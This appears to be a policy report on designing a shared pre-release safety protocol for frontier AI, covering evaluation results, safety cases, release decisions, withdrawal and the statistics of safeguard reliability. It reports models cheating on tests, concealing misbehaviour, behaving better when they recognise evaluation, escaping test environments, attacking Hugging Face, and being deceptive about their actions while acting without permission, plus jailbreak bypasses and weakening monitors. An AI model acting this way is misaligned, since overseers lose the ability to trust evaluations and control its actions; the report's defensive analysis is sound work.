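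The administration reversed its position in October. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name all of them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, had been blunter in September, when he said that a British AI strategy relying on the testing institute beyond the next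 two years "is unserious", as quoted in The Next Web.

If a shared protocol had named the UK institute as its only outside evaluator, American members could not have complied with both the protocol and their own government in September. A protocol should therefore require a qualified outside evaluator and list several that members can use. It also needs a rule for when a government asks for a delay, because a developer could otherwise treat the missing review as completed.

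### How test results mislead

In June 2026, METR got three incompatible estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from one set of tests, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods to improve the score. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the software tasks, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent set-up.

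| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None stated; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a protocol had set a threshold at 50 hours, the model would have stayed below it on METR's standard method, even at the top of the confidence interval, but crossed it on either of the other two estimates. A developer that could choose the method after seeing the results could therefore choose whether the model crossed the threshold. The protocol should specify before testing how cheating will be treated, and count a result as inconclusive if reasonable methods put the model on different sides of the threshold. Bengio and colleagues found that models were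 exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to one model.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. This was a reasonable judgement, but the independent test was inconclusive and OpenAI had supplied those benchmark scores, so METR had to rely partly on the company it was evaluating.

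Good behaviour in a test can mislead too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The researchers trained models to reason about written rules against covert action, such as secretly withholding relevant information. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 settings, the rate of covert action in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation. Covert action fell when the researchers made models more aware that they might be under evaluation, and rose when they made them less aware. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

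For a release decision, an evaluator should report how often a model appeared to recognise the test alongside how often it misbehaved. A low rate of misconduct is much less reassuring if the model recognised most of the tests. Checking the model's written reasoning for this recognition will miss some cases, since a model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct included cheating and concealing misbehaviour, but METR was somewhat reassured by how overt the problems were, because a company that notices and reports these would probably notice worse ones. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thought a traditional pre-release evaluation could not check for this, because an outsider would need deep access to the company's internal systems. One response is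 to use embedded evaluators, who have continuing access of that kind.

Biology presents a different problem because the best test is slow and expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

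The best single summary of these results is probably that the models of mid-2025 gave novices little practical help. Even so, the results would not have met the sample threshold for biological weapons suggested earlier, which requires a 90% interval entirely below a doubling. With four successes in one group and five in the other, the interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from roughly 0.3 to 2.3. If success stayed near 6% and AI gave no help, a trial would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

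Such a trial also could not fit into 20 business days. By the time the results appeared, developers had released newer models, and a finding about mid-2025 systems is little evidence of what a novice could do with one from late 2026. Members could instead pay jointly for a large trial every year or so and use it to check how well their quicker tests predict success in the laboratory. Between trials, they would still base release decisions on indirect evidence.

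### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a failure

A model fails a safety test when it displays the dangerous ability or conduct that the test is meant to detect. Completing a realistic cyberattack in a sealed environment, for example, shows that the model can carry out that attack, at least under those conditions. A model may pass because it lacks the ability, because the testers used poor prompts or left out the relevant task, or because it detected the test and performed below its ability.

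As a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The test fails 70% of models that have the ability and 2% of models that don't. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous rises to about 97%. If it passes, the probability falls only to about 23%. If better elicitation allowed the test to catch 95% of dangerous models, a pass would lower the probability to about 5%. This is why a shared minimum of effort matters. Without one, two developers can both report a pass even though one result is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

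A failure isn't always conclusive. For example, METR's figure of more than 270 hours included successes that the model had gained by cheating. A failure is most conclusive when the model carries out the dangerous task itself and someone checks how it did so. A developer should therefore be able to challenge a failure by showing that the test was faulty, but not to cancel it by rerunning the test until the model passes.

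A pass also applies only to the methods that testers had at the time. Users may later find better prompts or connect the model to new tools, which is one reason to leave a safety buffer below the threshold. A short test may also miss misconduct that occurs once in many thousands of uses. The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows the true value of the 70% figure in the example. Evaluators can estimate it from earlier models whose abilities became clear after release, but the estimate may not hold for a much more capable successor. That successor may be better at recognising tests, and it may complete the hardest tasks available, in which case evaluators could not measure the limit of its abilities.

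## Deciding whether and how to release

A developer needs more than test results to decide whether to release a model. Someone has to argue, based on the scores, the safeguards and the intended users, that the residual risk is acceptable, and someone else needs the power to reject that argument. They can also choose a limited release, in which the developer offers the model to fewer people or leaves out some of its functions.

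### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. A safety case makes a precise claim, such as "this model cannot help a novice make a known nerve agent". The evidence might include test scores, audits and records of past use. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Reviewers should examine this reasoning most closely, because the claim can be false even if every score is accurate.

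Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so the members still have to agree on what risk is acceptable. The paper also describes many types and degrees of deployment. A safety case should therefore specify which one it covers, because an argument for releasing a hosted product, which runs on the developer's own computers, doesn't justify publishing the weights.

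*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) groups arguments for a model's safety by type. The simplest, inability, is that the model cannot do the harm, even when skilled testers try to make it. This argument doesn't depend on assumptions about customers or safeguards, and it still holds if someone steals the weights. But it fails once a model crosses the relevant capability threshold, so developers of the most capable models can rely on it less and less.

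A developer can then argue that safeguards prevent the harm. The evidence comes mainly from people who test those safeguards by attacking them, so the argument is only as strong as their attacks. This argument can cover both customers who want to misuse the model and a model that might act against its instructions.

A third argument is that the model can be trusted not to cause harm, even though it could. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, lists four claims of this kind that OpenAI has asked Apollo Research to assess. They are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim supports the two before it, because a clean record in tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence if a model could hide its reasoning.

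Clymer and colleagues also considered deferring to an AI adviser with a good record. Developers would still have to show that the adviser can be trusted, which is much the same problem, so a shared protocol shouldn't depend on this approach yet.

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in September 2026, calling such cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several of the practices would work just as well for a release. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines by 卜, says that a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must reply. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability,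 the company must start its plan for pausing the affected runs.

### A short case and its weakest step

Consider a hypothetical model that has crossed the biological threshold. The members tolerate an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly probability of a successful attack, as in the earlier example. The developer wants to offer the model through a hosted interface, and its case might read:

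The claim is that six months of hosted access will keep the added risk below 0.1 percentage points a year. Without safeguards, the model would add 0.9 points, based on a laboratory trial and an estimate that ten groups a year attempt an attack. An outside audit of the security around the weights supports the premise that attackers can reach the model only through the interface. Refusal training, filters and monitoring are taken to remove at least nine-tenths of the added risk, because outsiders attacked them for 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers. Staff are expected to close any new jailbreak before an attacker can finish a weapon with it, because they took two days in drills. If these four premises hold, the added risk is at most 0.09 points a year.

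The third step is the weakest because nothing connects its evidence, a number of hours, to its claim about the share of risk removed. The margin is also very thin. If the safeguards remove 85% of the added risk instead of 90%, the model adds 0.135 points and the case fails. Attackers also share methods, so one leaked jailbreak could help all ten groups at once. The estimate of ten groups is doubtful too, but intelligence agencies could at least improve it.

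Making the case depend less on the filters would help more than adding hours of testing, though more testing would help a little. METR's example framework does this by having the developer check the identity of anyone who wants advanced chemical or biological functions and send other people's requests to a weaker model. It also requires thousands of hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak succeeding, and bars the developer from publishing the weights of a model at this level.

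### Who can say no

The people who write a safety case know the model best, but they usually work for the company that wants to launch it and have the most to lose from an objection. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the release decision on the advice of an internal safety group. OpenAI says a safety committee of its foundation's board oversees these judgements. According to the 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic would escalate high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, while Google DeepMind would send response plans to internal councils. Both companies' processes may have changed since.

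Under OpenAI's training guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each review the case for a training run, and any of them can veto it, according to 卜. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if each also had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound case, together they would block about 27% of sound cases. In practice, the reviewers work for one company and read the same evidence, so their mistakes won't be independent, and all three would miss a fatal flaw more than 2.7% of the time. This is the main reason to include a reviewer from outside the company.

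Pressure to launch can undermine a good release procedure. The New York Times, in a report carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, said that two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to keep the releases on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments. OpenAI responded that it took safety concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them and recognised that it needed to move faster on security.

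Staff also need to know that an objection won't cost them their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reported that they were accused of, among other things, sending information to an outside review group without following proper procedures, and that they maintained they had acted within their duties. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A protocol can make such disputes rarer by naming the people outside the company whom safety staff may contact and the material they may share.

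A shared clause on decision rights might read:

Releasing a model above a capability threshold requires written approval from the head of safety, the chief executive and a board committee, and any of them may refuse. An objection from the outside reviewer blocks the release for 30 days. After that, the board committee may approve the release only if it publishes a reply to the objection.

The chief executive could stop a launch alone but couldn't approve one alone. The board committee is less tied to the launch schedule, but it meets rarely and gets most of its information from management. An outside reviewer is independent but may be too cautious, since the reviewer would be blamed for an accident but wouldn't be harmed by a delay. The clause therefore lets the reviewer block a release only temporarily. Members could give the reviewer a full veto at the most dangerous level. METR's example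 framework does this for internal use of models that can automate AI research, requiring both a governance board and a third party to approve the safety case.

### The burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the release decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Their proposal leaves open who would enforce this requirement.

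In the previous section's example, a model that passed its test still had about a 23% chance of having a dangerous ability. Among 100 such models, about 23 would be dangerous. If objectors must show that danger is more likely than not, developers release all 100. If developers must bring the probability below 5%, all 100 wait for better evidence, including the 77 or so that are harmless. In the meantime, customers go without useful products, and defenders of computer networks go without tools they could have used against attackers. Small developers may never be able to afford the evidence.

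For catastrophic harms, the burden of proof should still fall on the developer once a model crosses a threshold or tests can't rule out that it has. A wrongly delayed model can launch later, and the developer holds most of the evidence an objector would need. Below the threshold, the harm from delay is more likely to outweigh the benefit, so anyone who wants to block a release should have to give a specific reason.

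### Between yes and no

A developer that can't justify a full release may be able to justify a smaller one. The main options differ in what the developer still controls afterwards.

| Option | What the developer controls | Main cost | How the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited testers | Who uses the full model | Gives chosen organisations an advantage | End their access |
| Reduced functions | Which requests the model answers | Blocks some legitimate work | Tighten or loosen the filters |
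| Staged access | How quickly the group of users grows | Makes most customers wait | Stop or shrink the current stage |
| Full hosted release | Accounts, monitoring and filters | Exposes the model to every kind of attacker | Switch the model off |
| Published weights | Almost nothing | Puts all later misuse beyond the developer's reach | No way to do so |

Anthropic's Fable 5 is an example of a model released with reduced functions. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for potentially harmful cyber work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a margin of requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter reaches only requests in that margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted that users would find it frustrating.

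Customers should know about such limits. A day after the launch, Goldman reported in Fortune that Anthropic had retreated from hidden restrictions after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Outside testers may also mistake a hidden limit for a lack of ability.

The case for staged access is that real use uncovers faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use. It took this as support for iterative deployment, its practice of releasing systems and improving the safeguards as problems appear.

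David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before he resigned, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" and wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. The disagreement depends on how bad the first failure could be. Staged access makes sense if early failures are small and the developer can repair them. But limiting the number of users reduces only misuse by people. It does little to contain a model that can itself reach other computers, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did without any customers involved. Each new stage therefore needs a limit on the model's access as well as on the number of users.

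A developer cannot take back published weights, because copies still work after it removes the original download. The safety case would therefore have to hold for as long as any copy survives, even against future methods of drawing out dangerous abilities. Researchers and businesses gain a lot from open weights, since they can study a model closely and keep their data private. A reasonable rule would allow publication only if the developer can argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities, even with the safeguards removed and after further training by skilled testers.

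### Conditions for withdrawal

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours. Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) logged his requests to Fable 5, which succeeded until 9:58 that evening and failed at 9:59. Withdrawing a model stops attackers from getting new answers, though they keep the ones they already have.

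Members need to agree in advance which findings justify such a step. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four questions: how far the method takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. A universal jailbreak that works on the first try and is already circulating online would score high on at least three of them. A drafter could use the scores in a clause such as this:

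A member suspends a function within 24 hours if an outside evaluator confirms a jailbreak in the highest severity class, if someone has used the function in a real attempt to cause a catastrophe, or if a new finding invalidates a step the safety case depends on. If the member cannot isolate the function, it suspends the model. The suspension ends if whoever requested it does not supply written evidence within 72 hours. After a confirmed finding, the member restores access only after the evaluator has tried the attack again and failed.

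The 72-hour rule allows a quick response to a frightening but weakly supported report without letting it keep a product off the market indefinitely. Members also need usage records to find out whether anyone exploited a flaw. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days for this reason, and it acknowledged that the policy had real drawbacks with customers.

### Four decisions of 2026

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The UK institute's April tests showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. In June, Anthropic likewise limited the successor, Mythos 5, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. By then it rated the model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

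Limiting the testers was sensible here, because defenders could repair some security holes before attackers had a comparable tool. But Anthropic chose which defenders got access, and its Glasswing partners included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A shared protocol would have required published criteria for choosing testers, so that a hospital network or a smaller rival could apply. It would also have required security checks on the partners, a log of how they used the model and a date for reviewing the restriction. The safety case would have rested on the partners' conduct and security, since the model was plainly able to find such holes.

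Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Government, private and internal testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, a step that Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

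The order followed the Amazon researchers' report. Their method led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the older Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

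On this evidence, the suspension was much broader than the finding justified, though most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and the government never published its reasons. A pause of a day or two might have been prudent while officials checked whether the bypass gave access to Mythos-level abilities, but nineteen days is harder to defend. Under the sample clause, the bypass would probably have scored too low for a mandatory suspension, and the government would have had to put its evidence in writing. An agreement between companies cannot overrule a government order, but an agreed severity score might have given officials a reason to choose a narrower order. The protocol should also require developers to be able to switch off one function or one group of users, which would have let most of Fable's customers keep using the model.

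Anthropic also argued that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. This is a fair objection to singling out one company, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable, because the other models may also be too dangerous.

Once OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If an alert indicated a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI released the model in September with a Critical rating and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

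A shared protocol would have required two safety cases. The one for the public version had to show that ordinary users could not get past the restrictions, because the dangerous ability was still in the weights. The one for the testers' version had to cover who the testers were, how secure they were and what the model could access while they used it. Both depended on monitoring, a safeguard that was weakening as the model's abilities grew. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged early that month that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax. Altman and Brockman have since proposed that the criteria for passing the first capability limit focus on whether developers can monitor their models. If that rule had applied in September, OpenAI would have had to show an outside reviewer that its monitors still worked on Astra.

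**GPT-6.1 Astra.** Later that month OpenAI scrapped the release of Astra's successor. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was more deceptive than Astra about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where this might be unsafe.

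OpenAI deserves credit for stopping the launch and explaining why. But Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. It is therefore only limited evidence of what the company would do under greater pressure, for example if customers loved a model that safety staff distrusted.

None of the reported faults was a new dangerous ability, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have passed a protocol based only on capability thresholds. A shared protocol would also need a rule on conduct, for example that a model that behaves worse than its predecessor by more than an agreed margin cannot move to wider use, inside or outside the company. It would need an absolute limit too, because a model slightly better than a deceptive predecessor may still be deceptive. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base. Evaluators of those models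 should use new tests of deception and permission-seeking, since further training could teach a model to pass the old tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

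## Why partial protection is easier to reach than sufficient protection

A developer can claim partial protection by showing only that a safeguard helps, and a few hundred attacks run with the safeguard on and then off may be enough to show this. To claim sufficient protection, the developer must also rule out failures it has never seen that could push the residual risk above the agreed limit.

Ordinary risk management aims for sufficient protection. Ziosi and colleagues describe mitigation as reducing a risk until it is acceptable, so a safeguard that lowers a risk without making it acceptable is not enough. Anthropic's earlier policies promised sufficient protection. Its current policy recommends that standard for the whole industry and separately lists what the company itself plans to do. Anthropic gives competition as the main reason for the change, though it also cites technical doubts.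 The company expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for ordinary biological and chemical misuse, but it doesn't guarantee this because attackers continually adapt. It also offers no guarantee on sabotage by AI, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

### The argument

The case that sufficient protection is much harder to reach has four premises:

1. To show that protection is sufficient, a developer needs an upper bound on the residual risk.
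2. Tests provide a bound only for the kinds of situation they sample.
3. A much more capable model can act in ways that fall outside the sample.
4. Nobody can correct some failures afterwards, so the developer can't wait for experience to supply the missing evidence.

If all four are true, a developer could have good evidence that every safeguard helps and still lack good evidence that the release is safe enough, even if it is.

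The need for an upper bound is the least disputed premise, although the bound doesn't always have to be very low. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) gave the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the overall risk. Similarly, an AI model that helped defenders repair their networks might prevent more harm than it caused. Members could reasonably tolerate more risk from such a model, but they would still need an upper estimate of the harm to compare with the benefit.

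### What a clean test record can show

If a safeguard fails on each attack with probability *p*, and the attacks are independent, it survives *n* attacks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%, since a safeguard with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. For small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback call this the Rule of Three and state that it requires independent trials.

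| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 300 such operations has good evidence against a death rate above 1%, but very little against a rate of 0.1%.

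The hypothetical safety case in the previous section relied on 3,000 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. If each hour counted as an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the jailbreak rate would be one per 1,000 hours. A hundred attackers working ten hours a day would put in 1,000 hours in one day. The true bound is weaker because the hours aren't independent, since the same testers return to similar ideas.

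The rule gives the worst rate that fits the record, and the actual rate may be much lower. Littlewood and Strigini therefore also worked out what an observer should expect. If an observer with no useful prior information sees a program run for some period without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within another period of the same length. So an observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first watch the program run that long without failing. Someone who already has strong grounds for trusting the program can reach the same confidence sooner, but most of that confidence comes from those grounds and very little from the test. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants a median of a million hours to the next failure must essentially believe in that figure before the test starts.

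Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA, also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If engineers ran 10,000 copies side by side, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, and with ten the average wait would be about 114,000 years.

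Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini studied the test records of a command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault this way. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Jailbreaks probably follow a similar pattern, with testers finding the easy ones first and each later repair taking more work and removing less of the risk. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a newly patched safeguard needs a new test record.

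A good objection to applying these old results to AI is that software tests have become very cheap. An automated system could send three million prompts to a filter in a few days. Even in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could be tested to extreme reliability in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. He also thought that measuring reliability was unlikely to be practical in every case.

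Littlewood and Strigini accepted much of this objection in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests could show, and agreed that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But when the number of trials is no longer the constraint, the quality of the test matters more. Someone still has to decide whether each result counts as a failure. If an automated grader misses half the harmful answers, a clean record of three million prompts supports a bound on the failure rate of two in a million instead of one. If it misses every harmful answer written in a certain code, the record gives no bound for those answers.

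Members of a shared protocol could therefore get quite strong statistical evidence about some parts of their safeguards, such as how a filter responds to known kinds of request, but not about whether novices can make a weapon with a model's help. The 2025 biology trial had 153 participants, and a trial with three million is not feasible.

### Outside the sample

A bound from testing holds in real use only if the tests resemble that use. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no method for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. For AI, the difference between testing and use can be larger because some users are trying to make the safeguard fail. A filter might stop 99.999% of harmful requests chosen at random and still have one weakness that works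 every time. Once an attacker finds that weakness, the average failure rate no longer predicts how often the filter will fail. Models that can distinguish tests from real use also make the sample less representative.

Most of the evidence for a new model's safeguards comes from older models. Littlewood and Strigini examined a similar problem, in which an engineering team had succeeded with the same methods every time. If each project is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, and the observer begins with no information about that chance, then after *n* successes in a row the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Under these assumptions, a developer judging only by its record of ten safe releases would put the probability that the eleventh is safe at 11/12, or about 92%, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure.

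They thought the assumptions behind this formula were probably too favourable, because new projects differ from old ones. Nobody had a good measure of how similar two programs were, so nobody could calculate how much to discount the earlier successes. A jump in capability makes the discount larger. If the next model can write working attacks that its predecessor could not, the predecessor's ten months on the market without incident are little evidence about the new model.

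The break-in at Hugging Face supports the third premise, since the agents' coordinated attack fell outside what the testers had planned for. But better containment might have stopped the agents without anyone foreseeing how they would behave. Some safeguards depend very little on what a model tries to do. For example, a model on a computer with no network connection can't attack a server over the internet, however capable it is. Customers have limited use for such a model, though, so most releases have to rely on filters and monitors, which need to recognise what the model is doing.

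In other branches of engineering, designers change as little as possible at a time and build in a safety margin. They can test a bridge with far more weight than normal traffic because the strain rises smoothly with weight. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software usually lacks this continuity, since it fails on particular combinations of events and may work perfectly on very similar ones. AI developers can attack a safeguard harder than they expect customers to, which helps, but it's unclear how much harder they would need to attack it to allow for a model twice as capable.

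### Safeguards that fail together

Developers respond to imperfect safeguards by using several, so that one might catch an attack that another misses. Anthropic's 2024 plan for its stronger protections had four layers: controlling who got access, filtering requests and answers in real time, reviewing conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and looking for new jailbreaks so that staff could patch them quickly.

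Suppose three safeguards each fail against 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that there is also a 5% chance that the new model's abilities have jumped so far that it defeats all three at once. The total chance of failure is

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095,

or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the figure for independent failures. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The 5% is invented, but the table shows how strongly it affects the result.

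| Arrangement | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|
| One safeguard failing 10% of the time, 5% chance of a jump | 14.5% |
| Three such safeguards, 5% chance of a jump | 5.1% |
| Three safeguards failing 1% of the time, 5% chance of a jump | 5.0% |
| Three safeguards failing 10% of the time, 1% chance of a jump | 1.1% |

Going from one safeguard to three removes almost two-thirds of the risk. After that, making each safeguard ten times better barely lowers the risk, while reducing the chance of a shared failure to 1% removes most of what is left. A developer that reports only the failure rates of its separate safeguards could spend a year on improvements that hardly change the total risk.

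Experiments with ordinary software give good reason to expect shared failures. In the best-known one, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test inputs. The versions failed about 0.07% of the time on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explained that separate teams may make similar mistakes and that some inputs are hard, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely. However, in *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that using several versions brings some increase in reliability over a single version.

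Butler and Finelli also showed how much an estimated failure rate can depend on the assumption of independence. They considered three versions of a program, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given run, and a system that fails when at least two of them fail on the same run. At one run per second, independence implies a chance of about one in 100 million that the system fails in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. It would be hard to check the assumption through ordinary testing. In another of their examples, engineers who ran a system for 100 years would most likely see no shared failure, even though shared failures were a thousand times more frequent than independence implied.

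AI safeguards may share more weaknesses than Knight and Leveson's programs did. In one possible version of Anthropic's review layer, a small Claude model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a larger Claude model. This would save money, and the larger model should correct many false alarms. But a harmful conversation that the small model didn't recognise would never reach the larger one, and both may overlook the same coded language. An identity check fails for other reasons, such as a stolen passport, so it complements a filter better than a second filter would.

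Drafters can ask for direct evidence of shared failures. Testers should attack all the safeguards together and report the combined failure rate, because multiplying the separate rates assumes that the safeguards fail independently. They should also take every attack that beats one safeguard and try it on the others. If a monitor catches 90% of attacks overall but only 40% of those that got past the filter, the two share a weakness. To support a claim that the combined failure rate is at most 0.1%, testers would need to run about 3,000 independent attacks without one succeeding, and the result would apply only to the model they attacked.

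### Test intervals and safety buffers

A safety buffer is like the margin a bridge designer adds. The AI developer acts while a model's abilities are still somewhat below the level the developer considers dangerous, so that the model does not become dangerous before the next test. The buffer has to cover any improvement between tests, the time needed to build stronger safeguards and any ability the last test missed.

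Anthropic's first policy measured both the buffer and the interval in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). It called for a sixfold buffer and evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company moved to a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after initial training. The three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and one round had finished three days late because staff wanted to bring out the models' abilities more fully.

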